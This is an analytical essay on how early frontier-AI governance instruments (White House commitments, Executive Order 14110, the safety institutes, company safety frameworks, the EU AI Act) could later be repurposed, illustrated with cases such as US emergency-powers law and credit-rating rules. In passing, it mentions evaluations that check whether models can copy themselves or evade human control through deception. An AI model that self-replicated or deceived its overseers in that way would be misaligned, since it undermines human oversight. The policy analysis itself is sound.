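# Unintended Precedent Effects of Early AI Governance Instruments

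## The first AI governance instruments and what they were for

AI governance instruments are the rules, public bodies, promises, thresholds and testing procedures with which governments and companies try to control how people build and use AI. The first ones aimed at frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, date from 2023 and 2024. They are the promises companies made to the White House, a US executive order, government safety institutes in Britain and the United States, further promises made at a summit in Seoul, the companies' own safety frameworks, and the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. All of them had much the same stated purpose, which was to reduce the harm that advanced AI might do.

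Instruments can outlast the reasons for creating them. Once a government has a reporting channel, a testing office or a legal definition of a dangerous model, later officials can use it in ways its creators never considered or would have opposed. A precedent effect is any later decision that became easier or possible because of something an earlier instrument left in place.

### Training compute and model evaluations

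In 2023, governments needed a way to identify which AI models were powerful enough to worry about. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold the US government chose.

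A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Its advantages are mostly practical. Companies can estimate training compute before training starts, the calculation costs little, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler still called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommended using it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

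Much of that scrutiny consists of model evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues distinguished tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation, from tests of whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm.

Such tests are hard to design. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described an ideal test for weapons risk. Researchers would ask people without training to make and release a biological weapon with a model's help, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators can substitute laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, but most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score is reassuring, but a good score proves much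 less, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon.

### The instruments, from July 2023 to August 2024

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, where officials announced that the seven companies had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. In the same announcement, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials promised an executive order and said they would pursue bipartisan legislation.

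The most detailed of the eight commitments concerned red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws. Companies would check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, whether it could copy itself, and whether it discriminated. They would also share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The other five commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, make AI-generated images and sound recognisable as such, publish reports on major new models, prioritise research on social risks, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

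Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best model the company already had.

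Biden turned part of this into a legal duty on 30 October 2023, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the federal government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
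- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

The order's definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control. Until the Commerce Department had worked out technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The duty gave officials information about models but no power to block their release.

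In the same week, the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. It set no rules, and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach.

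Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models for their usefulness to criminals and terrorists, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and any signs that people might lose control of them. The document also stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

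The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff would help develop standards for testing models, provide testing environments for researchers, and support the department's new tasks under Biden's executive order.

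Companies were meanwhile writing rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. British ministers had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

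Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, called the promises in these documents if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, and would release only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Anthropic based its safety levels on those used in biological laboratories, with stricter security at each level. Google DeepMind described possible safeguards but would decide case by case which ones a given capability required.

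At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in France. They included Zhipu.ai from China, Samsung from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to defining thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explaining how it will stay below them. "In the extreme", if no safeguard is sufficient, the companies commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. None of the other voluntary instruments came as close to a prohibition, though the companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their governments "as appropriate".

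The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was the only statute in the group. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

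### Why governments asked for reports and tests

The governments in this group asked developers to report, test and publish. None set a maximum size for AI models or banned a level of capability, mainly because officials knew too little to do so. British ministers wrote that governments needed to understand the technology better to develop effective policy. Most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results.

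The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connects the new institutes with the Collingridge dilemma, a familiar problem in technology policy. Governments know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. A body that gathers information quickly, before anyone has to decide on rules, is one way to ease the problem.

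*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, considered a stronger measure, licences for frontier models. A developer would need government permission to release a model widely, and perhaps even to train it, much as drug makers and airlines need permission. The paper advised against licensing the models of 2023 because the burden could exceed the risk, and it noted that robust evaluation methods did not yet exist. It recommended starting with standards and reporting, and reserving licensing for the highest-risk activities if other approaches proved inadequate.

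Procedures were also easier to agree on. As Karnofsky pointed out, an if-then commitment does not require people to agree on how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect danger soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it can expect a company to do little more than run some tests. Reaching that agreement meant leaving the next step vague. A reporting duty lets an official know what a developer is doing, but leaves fairly open what the official may then want to do about it.

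### Legal and political precedent

A binding precedent is a court decision that certain later courts must follow in similar cases. None of the instruments described here was a precedent in that sense. The executive order and the AI Act bound those they applied to, but neither required another government, or a later one, to do anything similar.

A political precedent makes similar steps easier to take without obliging anyone to take them. A later step may need less justification because people have already seen someone take one like it, or less work because the definitions, staff and forms already exist. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point with examples from the early internet, arguing that early governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies".

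Later texts were already reusing earlier wording within the period. The Seoul text repeats all eight White House commitments, in the same order and in largely the same words, as "current best practices". A list that seven American companies had agreed with one government became an international baseline for 16 companies ten months later. The executive order may also have borrowed wording. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous capability. Less than four months later, the third example in Biden's definition was "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The similarity would be an odd coincidence, but the order credits no source for the phrase, so the link is an inference from the wording.

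### Hopes and doubts at the time

Supporters mostly wanted voluntary practice to become law. The companies intended their White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and officials called them "an important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS, commenting in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Tech Monitor after the Seoul summit, said that regulatory measures would have to accompany the new promises. Karnofsky gave the most detailed reasoning, which was that companies would try different tests and safeguards, find out which were workable, and so give regulators a framework that had already been used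 to some extent.

The linguist Emily Bender and the policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke told Tech Brew (2023) that they expected little from the White House commitments. They pointed instead to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had just opened an investigation into OpenAI. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitments did not specify who would do the testing or what it would look like. By the time of the Seoul summit, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models for testing before release had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a report cited by Computer Weekly (2024).

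The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this mattered less for a first filter than she supposed, but accepted that regulators would have to update the thresholds as developers learned to get more capability from less compute.

Some of the most serious warnings came from people who favoured regulation. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that premature government action could leave outdated rules in place and that regulation could strengthen the leading companies. They also feared regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the body meant to restrain it, particularly if the regulator knew less about the technology than the companies did. As safeguards, they suggested independent expertise, regular reassessment of the rules, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies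 they had overseen.

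## How an instrument comes to serve a different aim

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues worried about outdated rules and about companies steering their regulator, fears that also apply outside AI. Political scientists had spent two decades studying how training schemes, pension systems and labour laws came to do things their designers never planned, often with no change in wording. Economists had a theory of regulatory capture, and lawyers had argued about slippery slopes for much longer. These theories overlap a good deal, and differ mainly on who causes the change and what that person needs to cause it.

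### Repurposing, drift and layering

In *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, Thelen (2009) found that many German economic institutions survived two lost world wars, a foreign occupation and several changes of regime in the twentieth century, and that important changes to them came in quieter times. Scholars used to explain institutional change mostly through shocks. In the usual account, as Thelen describes it, institutions stay stable for long periods until a war, a revolution or a change of regime clears the way for new ones. Germany, with so many shocks, should have fit that account perfectly. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to *Beyond Continuity*, had already complained that scholars understated gradual change or dismissed it as minor adjustment.

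*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) divides such change into four types. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, while the other three leave the old rules in place.

Layering adds new rules on top of or alongside old ones. A government that introduces school vouchers can leave its neighbourhood schools unchanged, but over time the vouchers may undermine the way those schools get their pupils and money.

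Drift occurs when a rule stays the same but its effects change because the world around it has changed. The US minimum wage does not rise with inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress leaves it alone. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) points out that people who want a lower minimum wage need only block the updates. A fixed compute threshold can drift in much the same way.

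Repurposing, which political scientists call conversion, means using an existing instrument for an aim its creators did not have. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that workers who organised a union were also acting in restraint of trade, and so used the Act against labour with its text unchanged.

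Repurposing does not always make an instrument worse. In 1897 Germany's authoritarian government passed a law on vocational training to strengthen independent craftsmen, whom it saw as a political counterweight to a revolutionary labour movement. By the late twentieth century, as Thelen shows, the system that grew out of that law gave unions a role and was one of the foundations of their strength.

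Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change depends on how easily defenders of the old arrangement can block it and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rules. When defenders are weak, wide discretion makes repurposing likely, while tight rules tend to lead opponents to replace them outright. Strong defenders can usually prevent both, but they may be unable to stop others from adding new rules (layering) or neglecting the old ones (drift). By that reasoning, Biden's executive order was more exposed to repurposing than the EU AI Act, because a president can reinterpret or revoke an order alone. Changing the Act takes agreement among several EU institutions, so drift and layering are the likelier dangers there.

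Thelen gives four reasons why designers lose control of what they build:

- They cannot foresee every situation in which someone will apply their rules.
- They often had to compromise, and compromises produce ambiguous wording.
- The people who lost the original argument do not go away, and may later find a use for the result.
- Institutions outlive the people who designed them.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission illustrates several of these at once. Congress created it in 1964 through a compromise that left it weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. According to the political scientist Robert Lieberman, whose account Mahoney and Thelen summarise, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Enforcement went against those who had wanted a weak commission,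 even though they had prevailed on the text. The first AI instruments have a similar weakness in that their next steps are vague.

### Capture, and how hard it is to prove

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves the regulated companies better than it serves the public. As *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarises his reasoning, a few large firms have a great deal at stake in a rule and each consumer has very little, so the firms put far more effort into influencing it. They can do this without bribery, since regulators may depend on the industry for expertise or move between government and industry jobs, and firms can influence which questions reach the agenda.

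In an often-cited 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older, and concluded that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it".

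Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that scholars have repeatedly cited this letter as proof of capture. It proves only that one lawyer, possibly an interested one, expected the commission to be captured. They compare such evidence to a bitter quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The quarrel gives the police good reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

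Carpenter and Moss are just as critical of arguments that infer capture from a rule's results. Large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had met it. The economist Kip Viscusi presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule may have lasted because of inertia, because American laws are hard to change, or because the public liked it. Stigler himself had recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from its effects, but by that method almost any rule that happens to help a large firm will look captured.

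Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly serve the industry instead of the public, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture therefore needs evidence of something the industry did and of its connection to the outcome. Such evidence is scarce, and an article in ProMarket complains that too few systematic studies examine how often industry pressure, rather than some other factor, explains why agencies depart from what legislators intended. Capture is also a matter of degree, as Moss and Carpenter write in the conclusion of their book, so a regulator can favour an industry on some questions and still protect the public on others.

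The same standard applies to claims that AI companies have shaped the rules that govern them. Capture can also work through repurposing or drift. For example, corporations that the Sherman Act should have restrained turned it against unions. But capture theory is about industries, so it does little to explain why a president or minister might redirect an instrument for political reasons, possibly against the companies' wishes.

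### Function creep

When the US government introduced Social Security numbers, officials promised that nobody would use them as national identity numbers. But once the government had paid to set up the system, it was tempting to use the numbers for many other purposes. Critics call it function creep when a system or technology expands beyond its original purpose.

Hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but according to Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, nobody had written a paper on what it meant. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each extension looks like a small addition to what the system already does, but together they turn it into a different kind of system. For example, a nine-digit number that records pension contributions may come to identify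 a person everywhere. People would want to debate the second use separately, but because the change is gradual, they don't get the chance.

Function creep, unlike the Sherman Act case, may involve no single decision to redirect the system, and perhaps no hostile intent. The AI instruments most open to it are those that collect information, such as the requirement in Biden's order to report on training runs and model weights. Koops also observes that the term is pejorative. Calling a new use "creep" implies that it needed a debate, and people who think the use was an ordinary improvement will reject the label.

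### How a first step makes a second one easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh considered the problem from the position of someone who has to vote on the first step. He defined a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. B need not follow logically from A or be inevitable. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make the same point in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, where saying that one step leads to another means only that the first makes the second more likely.

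Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen. Registration might persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, or be one of many changes that each seem too small to resist. It might give gun-control campaigners political momentum, or put people off buying guns and so shrink the group that votes against confiscation. Volokh finds none of these four very plausible in this case. He takes the remaining two more seriously, and both concern cost.

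A gun register can make confiscation easier even if no voter, legislator or judge changes their mind about guns. Police could use it to decide which homes to search instead of searching every home, which would be expensive and would infuriate people who own no gun. The US Constitution also forbids searching every house in the hope of finding something, but a judge might accept an entry in the register as sufficient reason for a warrant.

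An invented vote on street cameras shows how this can work. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, and another 20 percent want simple cameras, without face recognition or a permanent archive. The remaining 60 percent want cameras with both features but would settle for simple ones. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30 percent think either system is too expensive and vote against it. The full system therefore fails with 42 percent support (70 percent of 60), while the simple system passes with 56 percent (70 percent of 80). A few years later the cameras are installed and paid for, so the cost objection disappears and the full system passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed.

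Experience with a first step can also make a second one easier. Officials who run a small school-choice programme learn how to run a large one, and if the small programme goes well, people who doubted the government's competence may drop their objections. If it goes badly, the larger programme becomes less likely.

Other routes do work through people's opinions. Many people assume that the reasons for an existing rule are probably sound, so they may accept further proposals that rest on the same reasons. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of a later serialisation of Volokh's article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains this effect. A ban can also create demand for its own enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) uses the example of marijuana. Some people would prefer to keep it legal, but once it is illegal they would rather see the law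 enforced harshly than lightly.

A clear line between the two steps offers less protection than it seems to. Volokh asks whether later voters, judges and legislators will draw the line in the same place. British ministers drew a clear line in 2023 when they wrote that their AI Safety Institute was not a regulator, but a later minister could draw it elsewhere.

A measure can also make further measures less likely. Gun registration, for example, might anger gun owners into organising more effectively, or prove so useless that voters lose interest in gun control. Volokh wrote mainly about legislatures and courts, and says he did not look closely at executive decisions. This limits how well his analysis applies to AI, because the early American instruments came from the White House and a government department. An official acting under existing law does not need the support of 60 percent of voters.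 Often the most important question for them is whether an earlier law or order already gives them the power they want.

### What an instrument leaves behind

Volokh advises anyone considering a new measure to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power it would give the government, and what else those would make easier. This list needs to change slightly for AI instruments, because they relied so heavily on definitions and voluntary cooperation.

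| What remains | Example from 2023 and 2024 | What someone else could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An order applying a defence-supply law to AI models | Cite the same law for a stronger demand |
| An organisation | The safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Give the staff and budget a new mission |
| A definition | "Dual-use foundation model"; 10^26 operations | Copy it into a rule with a different purpose |
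| Data | Reports on training runs and on who holds model weights | Identify which companies to put pressure on |
| Access | Companies' agreement to let governments test models before release | Object to a model before the public sees it |
| A habit of compliance | The voluntary commitments to the White House | Make a new request that companies find awkward to refuse |

Some effects of a governance instrument outlast it. When a president revokes an order, the legal duty in it ends, but officials still have the reports they received, other governments may have copied its definition, and companies have grown used to answering questions.

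Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on designing institutions for AI, observes that governments have often responded to unexpected events by using existing institutions, policy texts and legal frameworks, because that can be quicker than developing new ones. New institutions are also hard to change once they exist. Stix concludes that their design will constrain or catalyse later AI governance, and urges governments to consider this before they start building them.

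### Testing a claim of precedent

It is easy to find an early instrument and a later abuse that look alike. To show that the instrument had a harmful precedent effect, one has to establish four things:

1. The instrument came before the later decision.
2. The later actor used something that the instrument had left behind.
3. The result worked against the safety aim, meaning the reduction of harm that the instrument's authors gave as its purpose.
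4. The result would have been less likely without the instrument.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 reused the wording of the earlier White House commitments, and without that wording the companies might well have taken longer to agree. This precedent effect served the original aim, so it is not an example of an instrument turned against its purpose. A promise that a company quietly ignores is not an example either, because it has failed without being put to another use.

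Evidence that a later actor used an instrument comes in three grades. Direct use means the actor used the instrument itself, as agencies did when they adopted Social Security numbers for other purposes. Cited support means the actor cited the instrument as a justification. Resemblance alone means the actor did something similar, but nobody has shown a link.

People can easily read too much into a resemblance between an earlier measure and a later one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an example from Princeton. In 1993 an official of the Princeton Regional Health Commission, which was then concerned with minors' access to cigarette machines, said there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. This sequence alone does not show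 that action on the machines made the wider ban any easier. The commission may have become more worried about smoke, as many people did in those years.

The grades measure the link between two decisions, but a strong link does not prove that the earlier instrument made a difference. An official may use the most convenient power when two others would have worked equally well. A politician may cite a predecessor's order mainly to embarrass that predecessor's party. Decisions graded "Resemblance only" may still involve real influence, because a change in what people find acceptable rarely leaves written evidence.

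### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a government is deciding whether to create an instrument that would do good in faithful hands and harm in hostile ones, where "hostile" means anyone who would use it against its safety aim. A simple formula, offered purely as an illustration, gives its expected value:

value = (1 − p)B − p(1 − q)H

B is the benefit if faithful actors control the instrument, and H is the harm if hostile actors do. The chance that hostile actors gain control is p, and the chance that they would have had the same power without the instrument is q. The formula counts only the share 1 − q of the harm, because the rest would have happened anyway.

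With invented values of B = 10, H = 30 and p = 0.3, if the hostile actor depends entirely on the instrument, q is 0 and the value is 7 − 9 = −2, so the government should not create it. If there is a 60 percent chance that the actor would have had the same power anyway, q is 0.6, the expected harm falls from 9 to 3.6, and the value rises to +3.4, even though B, H and p are unchanged. The value becomes positive when q exceeds about 0.22.

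The formula also gives the highest risk of hostile control that a government should accept, which is B / (B + (1 − q)H). With these numbers, that is 25 percent if q is 0 and about 45 percent if q is 0.6. Two people who both put the risk at one in three can therefore disagree about whether to accept the same instrument because they assume different values of q.

Most disputes about precedent are about q, because the other parts of the argument are easier to check. Dates are public, officials often name the law or body they are using, and people can observe the result even if they disagree about how harmful it was. But nobody can observe what the same official would have done without the instrument. Volokh wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes and largely gave up for this reason. Confiscation of some guns followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh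 thought the registers had probably made confiscation easier, but accepted that it was impossible to be sure they had helped to cause it.

Some evidence bears on q. The value of q is high if the official had another legal power that would clearly have served. It is higher still if the official had already used that power in a similar case, or if governments elsewhere did the same thing without such an instrument. It is low if the official tried other routes first and failed, or acted within days using staff and data that would otherwise have taken a year to assemble.

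Among other omissions, the model accounts for what would have happened anyway only when estimating the harm. Companies might also have run the same safety tests without the instrument, so part of B may not be due to it. If that chance is also 60 percent, the expected benefit falls from 7 to 2.8 and the value from +3.4 to −0.8. Anyone who defends an instrument by arguing that a hostile government would have found another way should also consider whether its benefits would have occurred without it.

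The value of p is also not fixed. A powerful instrument attracts people who want to control it, so raising B may raise p and H as well. The risk also grows over time. If each new government had an independent 30 percent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile government in three would be about 66 percent. The formula leaves out drift, which can spoil an instrument even when everyone who controls it is faithful to its original aim. It also leaves out cases where an industry has only partly captured a regulator.

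Without the instrument, a hostile actor may also gain the power later or with more difficulty, and a year's delay can be worth having even if the actor eventually succeeds. Finally, the formula sets the value of doing nothing at zero, but an instrument with clear limits might restrain a hostile official who would otherwise improvise something worse. Volokh similarly notes that, with slippery slopes, blocking a moderate first step can provoke a backlash that brings about the outcome its opponents feared.

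## Earlier reforms that were turned around

Volokh's difficulty in proving causation affects every historical example, but three American reforms have left records long enough to examine: a 1977 law on emergency powers, a 1975 rule on stockbrokers' capital and a 1970 law on environmental review. People later used all three in ways their drafters had not intended or had tried to prevent. A fourth reform, the National Transportation Safety Board, has mostly kept to its purpose for half a century.

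### Emergency powers

In March 1933, as his first act as president, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for four days. He claimed authority under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law for controlling commerce with wartime enemies. The country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic, so his legal case was weak. Congress approved the closure three days later anyway and amended the law so that presidents could use it in any national emergency they declared.

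*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history written for Congress, describes how presidents used emergency economic powers. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson restricted American companies' investment abroad under an emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. In 1971 Richard Nixon declared an emergency and put a 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports. A Senate committee then found that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933.

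Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It confined the 1917 law to wartime and gave presidents narrower peacetime powers, which they could use only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came at least in substantial part from abroad. The House committee wrote that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief". A president had to declare a new emergency for each threat, report to Congress every six months and renew the declaration every year. Congress could end an emergency by a resolution of both houses, without the president's signature.

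Emergencies declared under the 1977 act have been frequent and long. Presidents had declared only four emergencies in the four decades before the act. Casey and colleagues counted 69 under it by January 2024, of which 39 were still in force, and their September 2025 update counted 77, with 46 in force. Those declared in the 1980s lasted four years on average, those from the 1990s 11 years, and those from the 2000s 15 years.

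The number of declarations exaggerates the change. Presidents used to rely on the same few emergencies for decades, while the new law required a separate declaration each time, so part of the increase comes from presidents following the procedure. The wider scope of the declarations is better evidence of the change. Jimmy Carter's first order, in 1979, froze the property of the Iranian government. From 1990 presidents also declared emergencies about worldwide problems such as weapons proliferation, and in 2001 George W. Bush left the word "foreign" out of an order on the Western Balkans so that officials could freeze the property of people in the United States, including citizens.

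Congress had meanwhile lost its main check. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by resolutions that never went to the president. So in 1985 Congress switched to resolutions that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. By January 2024 no emergency had ended without a president's consent. But lawmakers also encouraged much of the growth. Since 1986 they have repeatedly told presidents to use the act's powers for sanctions, sometimes without an emergency. Some scholars cited by Casey and colleagues therefore see the act as a quick way to carry out Congress's wishes, while others see it as a source of unchecked power.

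No president used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for tariffs until February 2025, when Donald Trump announced them on imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illicit drugs. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner, citing the trade deficit. Some Chinese goods faced rates of up to 145 percent, according to the American Society of International Law. The Cato Institute, a think tank active in the dispute over the tariffs, estimated that they cost each American household $1,000 in 2025.

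On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, and the majority found no federal law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The dissenters replied that an appeals court had already read the same phrase, in the 1917 law, as covering Nixon's surcharge. Congress reused the phrase two years after that decision, so in their view it knew the phrase covered tariffs.

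Trump then withdrew the tariffs and proclaimed new ones under a 1974 trade law that caps them at 15 percent and 150 days. That law matters for the previous section's four-part test, which asks about timing, use, harm to the original aim, and whether the harm would have been less likely without the instrument. The timing is clear, and presidents used the act directly. The result defeated the stated aim of making emergencies rare and brief, although the dissenters would say tariffs were always allowed.

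Whether the 1977 act made the harm more likely depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. The act was probably better than no reform, because presidents would have kept wider powers under the 1917 law, including one that a court had already accepted as a basis for tariffs. But if Congress had repealed the peacetime powers without replacing them, Trump would have had to start with laws such as the one from 1974, whose limits are much tighter. Congress's most damaging choices were to copy an ambiguous phrase from the law it was trying to restrain, and to rely on a check that the Supreme Court removed six years later.

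### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a private company's opinion, usually given as letters such as AAA or Baa, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gave some of these opinions legal force.

The SEC used credit ratings in its capital rule to protect stockbrokers' customers. At least fifty brokerage firms had failed between 1968 and 1970, putting their customers' savings at risk, and the SEC wanted every firm to hold enough capital to pay what it owed. Because bonds can lose value, firms had to count them at less than the market price, a deduction known as a haircut. Safer bonds got a smaller haircut, and the SEC treated a bond as safe if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had given it a high grade. Before the SEC changed the rule in 2014, the haircut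 was between 2 and 9 percent for highly rated ordinary bonds and 15 percent for most others. A firm could therefore count $1 million of highly rated bonds as at least $910,000 of capital, but the same amount of unrated bonds usually counted as only $850,000.

*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, shows that ratings were added to the rule only after the 1972 draft. The SEC received 151 letters about that draft. Thirteen mentioned rating agencies, and nine recommended using their ratings. The brokers' trade association, for example, wanted the SEC to copy a rule that the New York Stock Exchange already applied to its members. Some SEC staff objected. Their own investigation had found that a rating office kept the debt of Penn Central, a railroad company, in its "prime" category until three weeks before the company went bankrupt in 1970. One official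 thought current market prices would be a better guide.

The SEC adopted ratings anyway, without defining "nationally recognized". In March 1976 it told one investment bank that the term meant Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. These three companies gained the most from the rule, but the requests in the archive came from brokers and their lawyers. The evidence of capture by the rating agencies is therefore weak by the standard Carpenter and Moss proposed.

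The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) states that the commission adopted the term "solely" to calculate these deductions. By then, legislation, foreign regulations and private contracts also used such ratings as benchmarks, and many of them referred to the SEC's term. Examples include a 1984 federal law on mortgage securities and federal pension rules from 1988. Agencies without the SEC's recognition found it hard to compete. In *Good Intentions Gone Awry*, White argues that the SEC was in effect limiting entry to the industry. It recognised only four more agencies in the following 25 years, and mergers reduced the list to the original three.

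Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, tested whether the rule made ratings less reliable. They compared companies that already had a Moody's rating in May 1975 with companies that Moody's rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978, and counted defaults up to 1987. Among companies with the same grade, those with the later ratings defaulted more often. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies that started at Baa, the lowest grade that counts as a safe investment, were 19 percent more likely to fall below it if their rating came after the rule.

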